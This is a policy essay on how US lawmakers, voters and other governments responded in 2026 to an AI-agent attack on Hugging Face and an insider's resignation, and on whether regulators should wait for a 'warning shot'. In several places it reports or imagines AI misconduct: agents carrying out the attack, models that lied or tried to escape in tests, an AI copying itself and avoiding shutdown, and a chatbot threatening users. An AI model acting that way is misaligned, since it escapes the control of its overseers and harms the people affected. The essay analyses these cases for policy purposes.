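The Senate negotiators got as far as discussing specific powers. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and sent government auditors to test their products. Companies could have gone to federal court to challenge a government decision to block a model. But within days of Coxon's resignation, the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, as Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that on 29 September, three weeks after the resignation, Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election.

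The most immediate obstacle was lack of time. The House had only the week of 14 September before a break that would last until after the election. By the 16th, the time to act before the midterms had essentially run out, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator John Kennedy told Everett and Gold that an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably impossible between the election and the start of the new Congress. He thought the only feasible idea was a kill switch that the companies themselves controlled. The window closed while public attention was still high, rather than through the gradual decline that Downs described.

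Trump was a more lasting obstacle. He called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said the government already had enough power over the companies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on 15 September that companies could regulate themselves and that the country would lose its lead over China if it adopted a moratorium. Trump would probably veto any bill, so Republican senators had little reason to make difficult compromises to pass one.

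The parties also disagreed about state laws. Part of the Senate draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own rules on some of the risks the draft covered. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred new state requirements on audits, incident reports and the disclosure of risks. Companies prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. But by September the states had the only binding American rules on frontier safety, and a weak federal law could have replaced them. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked senators to set a federal minimum that states could exceed, and 26 state attorneys general asked Congress not to override state laws.

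The bills gave the main role to different departments, as the table shows. Each department answers to different congressional committees, whose leaders rarely want to give up control of an important subject.

| Proposal | Department or body in charge | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft | Commerce | Demand proof of reasonable care and send auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | License independent assessors and suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
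| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Order a model's operator to slow it or shut it down |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Energy | Test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new agency | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced development until the agency exists |

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, was not part of the Senate talks and opposed a weak federal standard that overrode state laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and his Democratic partner, Richard Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own bill. The many proposals showed interest, but none had enough support to pass.

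Trump's opposition was probably the most important of these obstacles, because it would have remained even if Congress had stayed in session and settled its other disputes. But the negotiators' failure to agree on a text could also have stopped a law, without any need for a veto.

The White House accord appeared on the day the talks were reported to have stalled. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Nobody can enforce the accord. It may have reduced the pressure for a law by giving opponents an alternative to cite, but the talks were already failing, so it can't have been the main reason they stopped.

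### How much AI mattered on 3 November

The Democrats won far more seats than forecasters had expected. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of 1 December, they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Estimates of AI's part in this result vary widely.

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said data centres were crucial (23%) or a major factor (33%) in their vote for Congress (Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that they were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that only 1% of voters in his firm's survey named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of any option (Mills 2026, in *AI barely drove votes. Voters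 still wanted a crackdown*). Wiblin estimates that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing against the Republicans.

These results are compatible, because voters could call several issues major but would probably name only one as the main reason for their vote. The 56% measures how many people cared about the subject, and the 1% measures how many cared about it most. Neither figure measures how many would have voted differently if it had not been an issue. The NBC question is also a poor measure of concern about losing control of AI, because few opponents of data centres give distrust of AI as their reason.

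Some of the evidence for a large effect is weak. The day after the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost had records in favour of rapid AI development. The count was unfinished, and the figure means little without the same figure for Republicans who won. If 85% of all House Republicans had such records, about 13 of any 15 chosen at random would have them too.

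The survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo made a better comparison by controlling for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. In their August poll, opponents of data centres were still more likely to intend to vote Democratic. The issue may have won votes for Democrats, but people who had already decided to vote Democratic may also have adopted the party's position. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, which could have had either effect.

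The Texas race shows how hard it is to isolate the issue's effect on votes. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development" but announced during the campaign that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. He lost to a Democrat who said the pause was not genuine. Voters may have distrusted his change of position, or they may have voted mainly on prices and Trump.

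The local ballot measures are much clearer evidence of what voters thought about data centres. The side against development won 40 of 41 contests across ten states. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal for extra review of large projects. Other trackers counted differently. One, mentioned in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, had 33 restrictive measures passed or leading on election night, with about a dozen undecided.

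These places were not a random sample of the country. Ohio had 21 of the contests, and campaigners tend to seek votes where opposition is already strong. The Cato Institute and others have also noted that the measures ranged from bans to zoning rules and advisory votes. But support crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas had voted much alike.

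Buchanan's survey found similar attitudes towards the AI industry as a whole. When he asked voters which industries the Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Most voters had other priorities on election day, but many would apparently support action if politicians proposed it.

### What the election left unchanged

The newly elected Congress does not meet until January 2027, so it could not pass a law in 2026. Lieu wants the old Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before it ends on 3 January, but on 26 November the bill was still in committee. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would protect other customers from some costs of data centres but would not address loss of control. Senators had introduced that bill in September, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities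 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Most of the autumn's obstacles remain, including Trump's veto. With 56 senators, the Democrats need 4 Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, but 11 to reach the 67 needed to override a veto. An override in the House would take about 31 Republicans. Wiblin expects that winning this much support would require another shock at least as large as the attack and the resignation. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, hearings, and provisions attached to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill.

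The dispute over state laws has shifted but not ended. In November Trahan proposed a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Obernolte, her Republican partner, had not accepted the change by the start of December. A broad federal ban on state rules now looks unlikely, but companies and Republicans have less reason to support a bill that leaves states free to set stricter rules.

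Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a special committee on AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint one with the House. Cruz said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Some Democrats who expect to lead House committees have lobbied against creating such a committee in the House. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer had not taken a position on a new committee.

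Others object because they distrust the president's use of emergency powers. The Cato Institute argues that a power to shut down models could be used to punish companies the government dislikes. It wants courts to review such orders and the law to define a catastrophe precisely. A draft that Anthropic gave to legislators defines one as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A precise threshold limits abuse, but if officials must wait until a model has done that much harm, they will act too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

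### Nvidia and chip exports

In November a scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, drew attention to a different risk. On 29 October *The New York Times* had reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. The chief executive resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it.

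The government acted much faster on chips than it had on AI safety. On 16 November, 18 days after the first report, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its list of foreign firms subject to export restrictions. Both steps were binding, and neither needed a new law. Leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, but the bill had not passed by 1 December.

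Preparation helped here too, since legislators had several chip bills ready before the scandal. Having a rival country as the threat also helped. The administration had called fears about AI a hoax, but it was willing to restrict an American company's sales when the concern was China. As in the space race, alarm about a rival does not necessarily slow the technology, because better control of chips could slow Chinese developers without slowing American companies.

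The scandal probably took congressional time and attention that might have gone to AI safety. It probably did not stop a safety law from passing, because Kennedy and others had already doubted in September that one could pass before January. Democrats have promised to investigate both Nvidia's exports and how AI companies disclose safety incidents, so the two subjects may compete less in the new Congress.

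### Europe, Britain, Australia and China

Other governments changed their AI policies less during these months than the American debate might suggest, and the EU's changes followed plans made before the attack. The EU already had binding duties for frontier models, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers on 2 August 2026, a date legislators had chosen two years earlier. An amendment that took effect on 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, postponed the rules on high-risk uses until December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The Commission had proposed that delay in 2025.

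Britain had no comparable law to enforce. On 7 September the government published an AI policy update that listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill and a single regulator, which put the subject on the official agenda but did not commit the government to act.

Australia had decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws and to create an AI Safety Institute. The institute is a costly commitment, though a small one, and it cannot be a response to events in 2026. China's new rules on companion chatbots deal with a different danger and took effect on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's disclosure, so they were not a response to it.

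The comparison suggests that an incident at an American company did not by itself give other governments a reason to write new laws. The attack harmed a private company's systems and, unlike the fallout from Chernobyl, did no visible damage abroad.

### The wave on the four-step scale

The table gives the highest step that each result had reached by early December, and whether it had begun before 16 July.

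| Result | Highest step | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bills on frontier safety | 2. Official agenda | Some were |
| Hawley's investigation | 2. Official agenda | No |
| White House accord | 3. Voluntary commitment | No |
| Illinois audit law and California's two laws | 4. Binding or costly action | Yes |
| EU power to fine developers | 4. Binding or costly action | Yes |
| Local limits on data centres | 4, where the measures bind | Opposition was, though many votes came later |
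| American restrictions on chip exports | 4. Binding or costly action | The new rule followed the scandal, but similar bills existed |

The companies also changed their behaviour. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and in late September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that, after internal safety tests, it was shelving a model planned for October. These delays cost money, so they go beyond promises. But a company can end its pause whenever it chooses, and its competitors may not pause.

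All the binding measures on frontier safety therefore began before the attack, and later binding measures mostly addressed other issues. At the federal level, the wave had led only to voluntary commitment on frontier safety. The accord's two-year check is due in September 2028.

It is too early to call the second wave a brief alarm. By 1 December, 138 days had passed since Hugging Face disclosed the attack. At the same point after ChatGPT's release, the pause letter had appeared but Altman had not yet testified to the Senate. Companies made voluntary commitments on day 233 of the first wave and day 75 of the second. They acted sooner the second time partly because campaigners, officials and legislators could reuse proposals they had already written. Biden issued his executive order on day 334 of the first wave. The second wave will reach that day on 15 June 2027, when the new Congress will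 have been in session for more than five months, but Trump is unlikely to issue an order like Biden's.

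## Should anyone wait for a warning shot?

The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation put AI safety on Congress's agenda, but no federal law had followed by December 2026. Some advocates of regulation conclude that only a larger shock will bring one. Some opponents of early regulation also want to wait, because they think governments should respond only to harm that has already happened. Both groups are counting on a warning shot to arrive in time and lead to an adequate response.

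### Six premises

Waiting for a warning shot makes sense only if six premises are likely to be true. In 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier development proposed eight criteria for a successful warning shot, which closely match these premises.

| Premise | Criteria | How it could turn out false |
|---|---|---|
| An alarming event happens | Likely | AI systems seem safe until one causes a catastrophe |
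| It happens early enough | Timely | Dangerous models are already on thousands of private computers |
| People notice it | Visceral, sudden, unexpected | Incidents get worse so gradually that each one seems normal |
| People blame AI | Attribution | Investigators cannot tell whether AI was involved |
| Opinion turns towards restraint | Backlash | Voters want more AI for defence |
| A suitable policy is ready | Response availability | Legislators pass the only bill they have, which addresses something else |

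A visceral event makes a strong impression, a sudden one happens quickly enough for people to experience it together, and an unexpected one contradicts something they believed.

The whole argument can be doubtful even if each premise seems likely. Suppose each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

But the premises are not independent, and in principle the chance that all five are true could be anything from 0 to 80%. It would be 80% if they were always true or false together, and 0 if no two were ever false together, since their five 20% chances of being false would then add up to 100%.

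Some connections between the premises make success more likely. A public that already worries about AI is more likely to notice an incident, blame AI and want restraint, and its politicians are more likely to have a bill ready. Suppose the public is equally likely to be prepared or unprepared, and each of the last four premises has a 95% chance of being true with a prepared public and 65% with an unprepared one. Each premise still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all six are true rises to about 32%. Other connections make success less likely. For example, more capable models can do more damage, so an event shocking enough to change minds may come too late.

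There could also be more than one event. If three independent events each had a 26% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 60%. But events close together would involve the same president and mostly the same Congress, so whatever made one fail could make the others fail too.

### How likely disasters measure up

The researchers graded several kinds of disaster on every criterion except response availability, which they thought depended little on the event. A pandemic started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but hard to attribute. Scientists still disagree about the origin of the COVID-19 virus, and proving that a chatbot helped design a pathogen would be harder. The only evidence might be in a company's records, which the company might not have kept. Governments would also want AI to help develop treatments, which could turn opinion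 against restraining it.

Military uses seem even less likely to cause a backlash. Ukraine's general staff credits robots with cutting its soldiers' casualties by up to 30%, so the public has good reason to want more of them. Armies also tend to adopt AI gradually. The US military began developing Maven, which helps identify targets, in 2017. An estimated 80,000 personnel now use it, but the change was not obvious on any single day. Footage of an armed robot facing a crowd at home would be more shocking, though people might blame the police rather than AI developers.

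An attack on infrastructure would be visceral if it cut off fuel or water, and investigators can sometimes recognise AI agents by how fast they work. But people have expected such attacks for years, and many would respond by demanding better AI for defence. Anthropic made a similar argument for defensive AI in 2025, after attackers used its Claude model in a hacking campaign.

The researchers concluded that there might well be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response. Their grades rest on their own judgement, and they set a high standard because they want a halt. They also postponed studying the two kinds of event that mattered most in 2026: an AI agent acting beyond its operator's control and a public warning from an insider.

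The Hugging Face attack satisfied several of the premises. It happened, politicians noticed it, and OpenAI's admission left little doubt that AI agents were responsible. Two days later, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the new bill as a response to the attack. But politicians turned only partly towards restraint. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that at a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause, but senators disagreed about whether slowing down would hand China the lead. The premise that a suitable policy would be ready largely failed, since the kill switch bill might not have covered the attack. It is still unknown whether the attack came early enough.

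### COVID-19 as a rehearsal

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to frontier AI, doubt that governments would respond well to a shock. *Will there be warning shots?*, written for the book's website in August 2025, uses gain-of-function research as an example. Few scientists do the most dangerous work, and they think it has brought little benefit, so banning it would do little harm. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even the possibility that a laboratory leak started COVID-19 should have been enough to justify a ban, but most of the world did nothing.

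Soares argued in 2022 that if governments could not agree to stop gain-of-function research after a pandemic had killed millions, they would hardly restrain AI, which has a rich industry behind it and whose danger is less obvious.

Critics replied that governments sometimes fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. They pointed to Y2K and to the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons. Soares's defenders answered that AI is harder than anything governments have managed before, so past successes are not enough. COVID-19 is also a poor test of how governments respond to a clear warning, because its cause was in dispute. The United States did respond, though slowly and narrowly. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges in a note that by 2025 the country seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research.

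The events of 2026 support Soares's pessimism about laws more than his pessimism about attention. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that people shrugged when AI systems lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that slightly more determined attempts would not be news. The Hugging Face attack was news, and it led to bills and an investigation but no federal law. A 2022 reply to Soares suggested that a warning shot might persuade AI companies to slow down even if policy did not change. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are modest evidence for that.

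Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any warning shot would have to come from a weaker system. People could then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping to make a weapon, the chatbot's developer could say that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick. This is a serious problem for anyone waiting for an unmistakable sign, but people can still learn from weaker systems, as they did when they found out that OpenAI's test environment could fail.

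### Whether people would recognise the warning

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that a disaster becomes a warning shot only if people already understand what it would mean. They imagine an AI system that controls equipment in intensive-care units and kills several thousand patients. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest.

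Sputnik is a partial counterexample. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recalls that Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett dismissed the satellite as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". The public was alarmed anyway. Most Americans had paid little attention to earlier Soviet missile tests, but they already regarded the Soviet Union as a nuclear threat, so they needed no explanation of why the satellite mattered. The post contrasts that shared reaction with today's fragmented sources of information, which could keep people from agreeing that a warning had occurred.

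Experts may be harder to persuade than the public. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock of people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics would have changed their estimates most if evaluators had discovered an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, but even that would have raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%. A tenfold increase means they considered it strong evidence, but the odds would have to rise about a thousandfold to go from 0.1% to 50%.

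The post counts a warning shot as convincing only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development. That standard is probably too strict for predicting ordinary laws, which legislators often support without expecting a catastrophe. A contributor to *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* objects to a similar standard, which requires half of all sceptics to change their minds. The contributor argues that COVID-19 would probably not meet that standard as a warning shot for pandemics. The contributor also expects many visible AI failures, such as assistants threatening their users, and thinks these failures could convince most people that there is a serious problem.

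Polls from 2026 partly support the case for preparation. About three-fifths of Americans already feared a catastrophe before the attack, and more made AI a political priority afterwards. But people who expect AI to fail can also see its influence where there is none, as Mullin's remarks about the November outages showed.

Someone therefore has to investigate soon after an incident. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to assess the cause when AI systems malfunction and to advise Congress. This could speed up attribution, although the caucus would depend on others to share what they knew. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a framework for tracking signs of loss of control and reporting them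 to policymakers while they can still act.

### Whether politicians need a catastrophe

Other researchers argued in August 2026 that politicians might act without any catastrophe. They think most people have paid little attention to the danger but are not indifferent to it, so a harmless incident or an open letter could be enough. They also think comparisons with past disasters are misleading, because politicians could usually wait for an accident without risking their own lives, whereas a single AI failure could kill everyone, including them.

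The reaction to Coxon's resignation the following month fits the point about attention. Nobody had died, but three days after the resignation, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who said Congress should "act with urgency".

The argument from politicians' self-interest is much weaker. It works only on politicians who believe the warning, which Trump called a hoax. Fear for their own lives can also give politicians a reason to race instead of stopping. Supporters of the argument compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had tested one, but that understanding led the United States to build the bomb, and postwar attempts at international control failed.

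### How much evidence to ask for

Many opponents of early regulation want evidence of harm first. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probability estimates for an AI catastrophe are not meaningful because there are no past cases to check them against.

Dean Ball, a former White House official, told Wiblin in December 2025 that government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public should want something before the government acts. Ball takes the risks seriously and thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years.

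Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can stop the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Companies also have a reason not to write down dangers they discover, because opponents could use the documents in court. Even an honest record can mislead if a system works well until it suddenly fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

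Casper and colleagues base their answer on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

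They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute. California has since adopted several through SB 53.

The two sides agree more than their language implies. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, applies its high standard of evidence only to "highly committal" policy. It also calls for incident reporting, though it doesn't specify a role for regulators. Casper and colleagues complain that five of its authors did not disclose their ties to companies, which is a good reason to read the article carefully but doesn't refute it.

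They also compare calls for evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's calls for more research. That comparison is only partly fair, because researchers had strong evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking caused cancer, while experts still disagree about loss of control.

Casper and colleagues are convincing on process rules. A government can require incident reports before any warning shot, and without those reports it may never learn that one has occurred. Ball's view is more persuasive for permanent limits on what companies can build, provided the first serious failure leaves time to correct the mistake. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and redesign it, but AI developers cannot yet trace a model's misbehaviour to its source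 in the same way.

Anthropic's draft bill takes a middle position. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the government could stop a model before it did any harm, but only if it posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale the bill defines as catastrophic, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. A federal judge would decide. Without access to a company's records, officials might struggle to prove that a disaster was imminent.

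### What to prepare

Wiblin thinks willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater than it is today, so people should draft good laws now, while they have time to think. He expects the politics to be very different after a severe shock. Lawmakers now try to avoid interfering with AI companies, but the public might then want interference. Many of the legislators involved would know little about AI and would need a simple message for voters, such as "ban superintelligence".

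The earlier calculation shows why preparation could matter. If the other five premises each have an 80% chance of being true, but the chance that a suitable policy is ready is only 30%, the chance of success is about 10%. Raising the chance of a ready policy to 80% brings the chance of success back to 26%. Preparation would achieve less if no warning came, though some of the drafts could still help in ordinary negotiations.

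Some people want to prepare very large measures. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) recommends having something ready on the scale of the PATRIOT Act, the counterterrorism law that President Bush signed 45 days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, or the CARES Act, the March 2020 economic relief package. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available. The history of the nuclear conventions is a reason to prepare smaller versions too.

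A prepared proposal can also pass when it has little to do with the event. Yudkowsky and Soares note that officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks to do it, although the attackers' organisation was based mainly in Afghanistan. They think politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. But other groups could use the same disaster to pass weak federal rules that override state laws, or to give a president broad powers over companies he dislikes.

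Drafting early gives critics time to find mistakes in the details. ethanelasky reports hearing that draft conditions for government-licensed evaluators might exclude METR, for instance by requiring evaluators to be for-profit. This is second-hand information about unfinished text, but such a clause could easily survive if Congress had only a week to read the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order but give them 15 days to report an incident, and an agent could do a great deal in that time.

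*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that hardly anyone is working on how to respond to warning shots, and that ambiguous ones deserve particular attention. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to an outside server and engineers delete the copy within an hour. The company could call this proof that its monitoring works, while critics could call it an escape. If regulators had decided beforehand that any unauthorised copy requires an outside investigation, they could start one without first settling who was right.
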